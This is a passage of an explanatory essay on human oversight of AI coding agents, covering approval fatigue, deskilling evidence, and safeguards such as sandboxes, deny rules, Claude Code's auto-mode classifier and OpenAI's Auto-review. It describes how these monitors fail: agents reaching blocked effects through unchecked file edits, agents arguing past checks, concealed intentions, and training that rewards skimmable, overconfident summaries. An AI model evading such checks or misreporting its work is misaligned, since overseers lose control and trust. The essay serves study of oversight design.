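The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about the operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest, including emergencies, to the operator. Emergencies require a skilled operator who knows the current state of the plant, but the operator has had little practice since the machine took over the routine work and may not have followed what it was doing. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to agents, saying that the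 more a system can do alone, the less prepared a person is to step in when it fails.

A person can lose track of a run in minutes but may recover by reading what they missed. Skill fades more slowly, over months, and reading a log won't restore it.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this loss of awareness in a 1995 experiment on the out-of-the-loop performance problem, the difficulty people have taking over when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field, and had varying degrees of control over the decisions. The system then failed, and they had to decide without it. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of control people had kept affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had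 gone from actively working on the problem to passively taking in information.

The experiment suggests that someone who only approves an agent's steps will follow the work less well than someone who makes some of the decisions. However, it studied people taking over after a failure, whereas an agent's overseer usually has to notice the failure first, and a run that has gone wrong can look normal.

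### What happened to doctors' skills

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies Bainbridge's point about skill to office work. Lawyers learn to notice strategic omissions by drafting contracts, and the article raises the question of when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts will lose that ability. It offers no new data. The best measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen.

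A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

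The rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points with a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The doctors seem to have found fewer growths on their own once they were used to working with AI. The difference remained after statistical adjustment for other factors.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the season. Once the centres had AI, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist. This makes it less likely that doctors saved the easy cases for unassisted work, but it doesn't make the earlier patients comparable with the later ones. The researchers were surprised that the decline was greater at centres that had started with higher rates. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre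 with an unusually good three months is likely to do worse in the next three.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but the rise was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors.

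Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once people stop using AI. The experienced doctors in their study also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. For experienced doctors, the 95 percent interval for the odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, which is roughly 5 percentage points, compared with 6 in Poland.

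*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, although the study included only six doctors. AI that points out growths may teach beginners what to look for.

These findings are difficult to apply to agents. A doctor who uses AI still moves the camera and examines the bowel, but a programmer may hand over all the coding. Programmers who use agents therefore lose more practice and might lose more skill. But they also practise reviewing code they didn't write, and we can't tell from either trial whether that makes up for writing less of their own.

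### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim: "Oversight degrades the overseer." They think overseeing an agent wears down the attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work that oversight requires. They add that training may pass the damage on to the agent.

Companies commonly train language models on human feedback to make highly rated responses more likely. Mitchell and colleagues describe how careless approvals could enter this process. A tired user approves an action without checking it, the developer counts the approval as a success, and training makes similar behaviour by the agent more common. The agent then produces more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim, which encourage the next user to check less.

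Suppose an agent could end the aquarium task with a summary that gives only the saving, or with one that also says the youth price is an estimate. If tired users approve the first 95 percent of the time and the second 80 percent, training that rewards approval will favour the first, even though the second is more useful. The percentages are invented, but whenever approval doesn't match correctness, training can produce this kind of result without anyone intending it.

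The evidence for the steps in this argument is uneven.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| People check less carefully during a long session | Measured once: Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts |
| People lose track of a run when they leave it | Partly measured: logs show them leaving agents, and older experiments on automation found lower awareness |
| Long use weakens the skills needed for checking | Disputed: the two colonoscopy studies disagree, and neither involved agents |
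| Developers train agents on careless approvals | Plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present no measurements of it |
| This training makes agents harder to oversee | Conjecture |

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", but they cite related findings about chatbots, including that users prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily, a tendency called sycophancy. This makes it plausible that training on users' reactions could reward the wrong behaviour, though a user who likes being agreed with is different from one who is too tired to read a plan.

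They also point out that companies increasingly train models on feedback from other models, and argue that people's feedback can't be relied on to correct the problem. This trend could also weaken the loop if it means fewer careless approvals enter the training data. An experiment could train two copies of an agent, one on approvals by rested reviewers and one on approvals by tired reviewers, and compare how often new users catch each copy's mistakes.

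### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that these effects are modest and temporary. According to this objection, people learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete and will learn the same about agents, so designers shouldn't treat early users' problems as permanent.

Figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 offer some support for this. According to Blockchain News, new users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. The Decoder reports that the same study found experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the rate nearly doubled but experienced users still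 didn't interrupt in more than nine turns in ten.

Experienced users may have learned to stop approving every step and to intervene when something looks wrong, which would be encouraging, but there are other possible explanations. People who no longer see prompts can't refuse them, so they may just be interrupting where they would once have refused. An agent that runs freely may also do more in each turn and give the user more reasons to interrupt. And people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start, because those who disliked working with an agent would have given up sooner.

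The reported figures don't show whether the interruptions stopped mistakes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reproduced by The Greek Courier, notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves. Anthropic has since changed that default for many users, so the figures may not describe how people work now.

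Mitchell and colleagues first reply that agents differ from search engines. A search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent acts and asks the person to authorise what it does. This difference is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they can't adapt.

They also cite growing numbers of users who say they have trouble staying attentive, and early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. Neither answers the objection directly. Someone who expects people to adapt would also expect complaints in the first years of a technology, and a brain measurement during essay writing doesn't show whether a person can still find a mistake.

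Their last reply, that adaptation takes time and agents are changing quickly, is more convincing. A developer who learns one model's mistakes may find that the next model makes different ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which training models to reason better also made them invent or misuse tools more often, so a better model can bring new problems for its overseer.

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), an exploratory survey, found that developers moved towards more joint work with agents between 2025 and 2026. They also get plenty of practice, since Anthropic puts the average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. But new habits can make oversight better or merely quicker. To tell which, researchers would have to ask the same people to review agent runs with planted errors in their first weeks and again after a year, and compare how many errors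 they caught and how much correct work they rejected.

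## Reducing and dividing the overseer's work

Vendors and employers can reduce the overseer's work without waiting to see whether users get better at it with practice. They can build agents that ask for fewer decisions, let software answer some requests, or divide the work among several people. Someone still has to make the remaining decisions, which often differ from those a permission prompt asks for.

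### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. An agent can run commands there without asking for approval, because a bad command damages only what is inside. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can read files, edit one chosen folder and run local commands, but it has to ask before it uses the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from OpenAI's own use of Codex, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.

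Some agents run without permission prompts. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* requires anyone who leaves Claude Code unattended in this way to use a container, a virtual machine or similar isolation.

The user still has to decide what to put into the sandbox and check what comes out. A sandbox without a payment card would stop an agent from buying an aquarium pass, but it wouldn't make the youth price correct. It also doesn't protect the files inside it. Sandboxes take effort to maintain, too. Anthropic points out that users have to configure each new capability, and that anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

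Fixed limits forbid particular actions wherever the agent runs. Claude Code's deny rules, for example, apply even when the user has turned off all prompts. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that engineers at the self-driving vehicle company Nuro use these rules to block recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such limits because they save people's attention for decisions that need judgement.

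A limit works only if its author foresaw the problem and worded the rule well. Claude Code compares a rule with the command as written, so a rule against one delete command may not stop a Python program that deletes the same files. Users can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", which tells the agent not to send code to a shared repository. But the software shortens long conversations, which can remove the message that set the limit. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule instead.

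### Asking only when a mistake would be costly

Software can also sort actions by how hard they are to undo and how much harm they could cause. In Claude Code's auto mode, most edits to project files run without a permission prompt, because programmers keep old versions of their code and can reverse a bad edit.

A rough calculation shows why this makes sense. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, H the share of wrong actions the user catches, L the time needed to repair the damage, and t the time needed to answer a prompt. On average, a prompt saves time if

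p × H × L > t.

Suppose that a user takes 16 seconds to answer a prompt, about the median for the short prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested, and catches half of the wrong actions. If one file edit in 100 is wrong and takes two minutes to reverse, asking takes 16 seconds and saves an average of 0.6. If one database deletion in 1,000 is wrong and takes 40 hours to repair, asking saves an average of 72 seconds. The error rates and repair times are invented, but the difference between the two cases is so large that better numbers would rarely reverse it.

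The value of asking also depends on how attentive the user is. At the 13.6 percent hit rate of Anthropic's testers, the database prompt would save only about 20 seconds, which barely justifies asking. The calculation leaves out harm to other people, and including it would favor asking more often.

Sorting an agent's actions by risk is hard when the stakes aren't clear from the command. Deleting a folder, for example, is reversible if a backup exists. Anthropic notes that sending the same code to a repository can be routine or a leak, depending on who can read the repository, so its software now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

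The person still judges the high-stakes actions, but the vendor usually decides which actions those are and changes its decisions over time. In March 2026, Anthropic listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch among the actions its classifier blocked. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier allows pushes to the main branch of the repository the user is working in, although it still checks their content. A user who learned the old rule might still expect the classifier to block all such pushes.

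### Reviewing related actions as one batch

In batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows all the changes together, usually as a diff. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because related actions are easier to judge side by side. If an agent renames a function in 29 files and misses the thirtieth, each edit looks correct, but a reviewer who sees the whole set may notice the missing one. Similarly, the refusals by the agent that turned away mostly students looked reasonable one at a time, but a reviewer who saw them together might have noticed the pattern.

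One Nuro engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. and in the morning found three pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that someone can review before they join the shared code. The engineer had three decisions to make instead of responding to prompts all night, but each decision was much larger, and experienced developers already find it hard to review code they didn't write. If a batch is very large, the reviewer again has too much to read, as with a trace that takes half an hour to get through.

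Reviewing work in batches suits output that can wait as a draft. Payments and emails still need a check before they are sent, because a batch review would come too late. Mitchell and colleagues propose adding automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, and a second person's review for consequential actions. Passing tests can't establish whether the changes do what the user wanted, so the reviewer has to judge that.

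### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode goes further by having a classifier handle most of the requests that would otherwise go to the user. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, but it ignores very broad allow-rules, such as the one that permits any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. It then runs most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder without review, and sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, to the classifier.

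According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue its way past the check, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also removes the results of the agent's tools, because a web page or file may contain hidden instructions. Another program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

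Anthropic also tested the classifier with the explanations and results included, and it did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but also blocked things users had plainly requested.

If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never typed that number, a classifier that doesn't see the results can't tell whether the agent found the number in a list or made it up. A person could check the full trace to find out.

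The default rules block, among other things:

- running code straight from the internet
- sending sensitive data to outside services
- changing live production systems or granting access permissions
- permanently destroying files that existed before the session
- merging a pull request that no person has approved.

Under the last rule, a human still reviews the work at the end, even though software approves the steps along the way. Users can lift many of the blocks, but only by giving specific permission. Telling the agent "You can force-push" does not permit it to overwrite a shared branch, because the user hasn't said which branch.

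When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach, and the user gets a notification. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. In an unattended run, the agent skips the blocked action and continues with other work.

Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, after Anthropic extended the defaults it announced in August and October 2026. There are exceptions, such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. Users can switch back to manual approval, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

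### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier Anthropic described in March works in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower stage, where the model reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions that went beyond what someone had authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

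| | Ordinary actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17 percent miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could be roughly 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on those.

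In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Someone who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The classifier is weakest at the authoriser's task of deciding whether the user has consented, and the user is best placed to do that.

The low false-alarm rate is an advantage. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, as in the earlier calculation for permission prompts, then out of 10,000 actions the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. About one block in six would stop something dangerous, compared with fewer than one in 200 of the user's refusals in that calculation.

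An independent test produced much worse figures. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the limits or risks of the work were not. Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier does not check, and agents often used such edits to get the same effect as a command.

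Even among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it blocked 29.7 percent of the unauthorised ones and 31.9 percent of the acceptable ones, so on these tasks it could barely tell them apart.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81 and 17 percent to the different tasks. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since their test in April. But people often give vague instructions, and Anthropic's account of the misses points to the same weakness. A user who relies on auto mode can reduce the risk by saying exactly what the agent may change.

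### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex still works within the same sandbox limits, but a second agent now reviews its requests to exceed them. That agent considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. Trębacz and colleagues separate the two agents because the one doing the task is built to finish it, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. People who oversee their own agents face the same conflict.

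In the illustration, 720 of the 10,000 actions went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three, so the user answered three requests instead of 720.

Auto-review refused 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, and approved 99.1 percent of a sample of real requests that users had approved. It therefore rarely interrupts people, but the second figure doesn't cleanly measure false alarms, because tired users may have approved some requests they should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. It never checks what an agent does inside the sandbox, and an agent that hid its intentions could submit a request that looks harmless.

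Adversarial testers found ways past both companies' systems, although Anthropic reports that its changes cut the classifier's miss rate on their attacks from 12 to 7 percent.

### Whether software should answer for the user

Anthropic argues that auto mode should be compared with what users actually do, and its testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. This argument is strong for users who have already stopped reading prompts, but weaker for careful ones. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

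Critics accept that constant prompts don't work but object to relying on the classifier that replaces them. Willison, who pointed out how many dangerous commands the classifier still lets through, would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. That doesn't depend on a person or model recognising a bad action in time, but it rules out much of the work people want agents to do, such as changing a company's cloud settings.

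The other objection is that users lose sight of the work, as Mitchell and colleagues warn. Auto mode makes this more likely. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic's documentation says auto mode also nudges the agent to keep going without asking clarifying questions. Such a question might have been the parent's only chance to learn that the agent couldn't find the youth price.

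If the classifier blocks three actions in a row after two hours of work, the user has to decide whether to allow an action already flagged as dangerous, without having followed what led to it. In manual mode they would have seen every command, although someone who approved them all by habit might know little more. Anthropic compared the numbers of dangerous commands and harmful sessions but not how well users understood the run, so its results don't show how much awareness people lose.

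The two sides disagree less about the riskiest work than their argument suggests. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and some of its customers already do. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the business-software company Gusto, switches out of auto mode for such changes and checks each tool call himself. He told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

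Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their example shows that people can divide the work this way, not that most users do. Users also have to notice when the stakes have risen if they are to switch back to reviewing by hand. Someone who reviews by hand only occasionally will be less practised at it, but may also be less tired.

### Dividing approval among people

Mitchell and colleagues call for an agent's work to be approved by someone who doesn't benefit from the approval. In the billing example, the engineer with a colleague waiting would send the request for an administrator role to someone on the security team, who gains nothing from approving it quickly. This addresses the conflict between finishing a task and checking it, but it takes a second person's time. That person also may not know what the engineer meant to permit, so the engineer would still have to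 state the purpose of the request.

The separation also fails if the security team's manager rewards the team for clearing requests quickly. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want employers to reward good oversight and drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses. With the plainest prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused 45 percent of unsafe requests and 8.3 percent of harmless ones. If two such people reviewed every request independently and either could refuse it, together they would stop

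1 − (0.55 × 0.55) ≈ 70 percent

of unsafe requests, and about 16 percent of harmless ones. In practice, the gain would probably be smaller. Two people who read the same uninformative prompt are likely to miss the same things, and each may check less carefully because the other is there. It would help to give them different jobs, for example by asking the user whether the action fits the request and a specialist whether it is safe. Mitchell and colleagues suggest second reviews only for consequential actions, which also keeps the cost down.

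For fatigue, they recommend enforced breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, and rotation between tasks or between work with and without AI. Rotation may also preserve skill, since a programmer who regularly writes code unaided keeps practising the skills a reviewer needs. The decline among Anthropic's testers gives some reason to limit session length, but the experiment didn't test whether a break restores attention. Shifts also create a difficulty, because the person who takes over has to work out what the agent has been doing.

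Passi and Singh ask employers to give overseers dedicated time, training and staff, and to treat oversight as part of the job instead of an informal addition to a full workload. Reading eight agent runs a day, at half an hour each, would take four hours. An employer who assigns that work without removing any other is in effect asking people to skim. Passi and Singh also want organisations to say who may stop an agent, withdraw its passwords, order a new run or challenge a result before anyone relies on it.

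### Planted errors and airport screening

An employer can test reviewers' attention by planting known errors in an agent's work and recording whether the reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and propose that a reviewer who misses one could get a break, a rotation or more training.

Airports have done something similar for years. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. This tests the screener and makes weapons appear more often in the images, which helps because people often miss things they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained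 one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

Wolfe and colleagues later tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners on simulated bags in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013). The screeners caught more threats when half the bags contained one than when at most one in twenty did. They were also better at finding rare threats after a block of bags with frequent threats and feedback on every answer, partly because they had become more willing to report a threat.

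This result is encouraging for planted errors, but it shows only a short-term improvement, which may have come partly from practice. The threats were also visible in the image. Planted errors might make users of agents less reluctant to refuse, but they can't supply information that a prompt leaves out, such as what report.csv contains.

Measuring one person's attention takes many planted errors. A reviewer who catches eight out of ten could have a true hit rate from about 49 to 94 percent, so ten errors aren't enough to tell an excellent reviewer from one who misses half. Each planted error also takes time away from real work. The test also has to be harmless. An employer could ensure this by changing only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did with its testers.

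Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer who collects review times and missed errors to protect overseers' attention could later use them in performance evaluations. The measures may also stop working once overseers know about them. An overseer judged by reading time can leave a prompt open while doing something else, and one judged by missed errors can refuse too many requests. Keeping only team averages would protect individuals, but the employer then couldn't tell who needs a break.

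### Access to records after a failure

Employers who buy an agent may depend on its vendor for the records that explain a failure. Passi and Singh recommend that employers demand audit rights before adopting an agent, including access to the relevant logs, independent assessment, and clear rules on what data the vendor keeps and discloses. They also recommend defining in advance what counts as an incident and who can order a review. They count failures of method as incidents, as well as security breaches, so the fruit-fly result that was right by chance would qualify.

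Audit rights can change what happens to the person who approved the action behind a failure, though they don't prevent the first failure. If a thief used the administrator role that the engineer had granted, an investigator with full records could see the wording of the prompt and the harmless requests before it, as well as the approval. A large company may be able to negotiate audit rights, but someone with an ordinary subscription generally has to accept the vendor's terms.

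### Comparing the remedies

In the table, "in use" means that people already work this way, but without a controlled comparison of the errors they catch.

| Remedy | Obstacle it addresses | Main cost | Tested with agent users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Too many prompts | Setup, and tasks the agent can't do | In use; OpenAI counted the prompts avoided |
| Fixed limits | Too many prompts | Gaps in the rules | Yes, in a simulation; users' own policies blocked less overreach than step-by-step approval |
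| Sorting by stakes | Too many prompts | Harm from actions in the wrong category | In use |
| Batch review | Related actions shown separately | Mistakes found late | In use |
| Automated approval | Approval fatigue | Missed actions, and less awareness of the run | Yes, mostly by vendors |
| Forcing functions and comprehension gates | Acceptance without thought | Extra effort | Partly; no clear gain over an ordinary button for plans, and no results yet for prompts |
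| Redesigned displays | Records that are hard to check | Design work, and possible false confidence | Yes, in small studies with no clear gain in errors caught |
| Separate approver | Conflict between finishing and checking | Another person's time, and less context | No, borrowed from work on organisations |
| Second reviewer | Errors one person misses | More review time | No |
| Rotation and breaks | Tiredness and fading skill | Handovers and slower work | No, borrowed from other kinds of work |
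| Planted errors | Inattention to rare dangers | Surveillance and wasted time | Only to measure attention; the evidence of improvement comes from airport screening |
| Protected review time | Too much to read | Wages | No, a recommendation based partly on fieldwork |
| Audit rights | Missing records and unfair blame | Negotiation and storage | No |

These remedies can help or hinder one another. Automated approval removes most harmless prompts, so a larger share of the remaining prompts involve dangerous actions. The airport results suggest that people would then look more carefully. But a user who sees three requests in 10,000 actions knows less about the run when each arrives, and never sees the dangerous actions that the software approved. An employer could make up for some of this with batch reviews and planted errors, if reviewers have time for both.

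The parent with the aquarium question has no second reviewer, no shifts and no audit contract. They can withhold the payment card from the agent until they have checked the price, but otherwise they depend largely on the limits and defaults the vendor chose.
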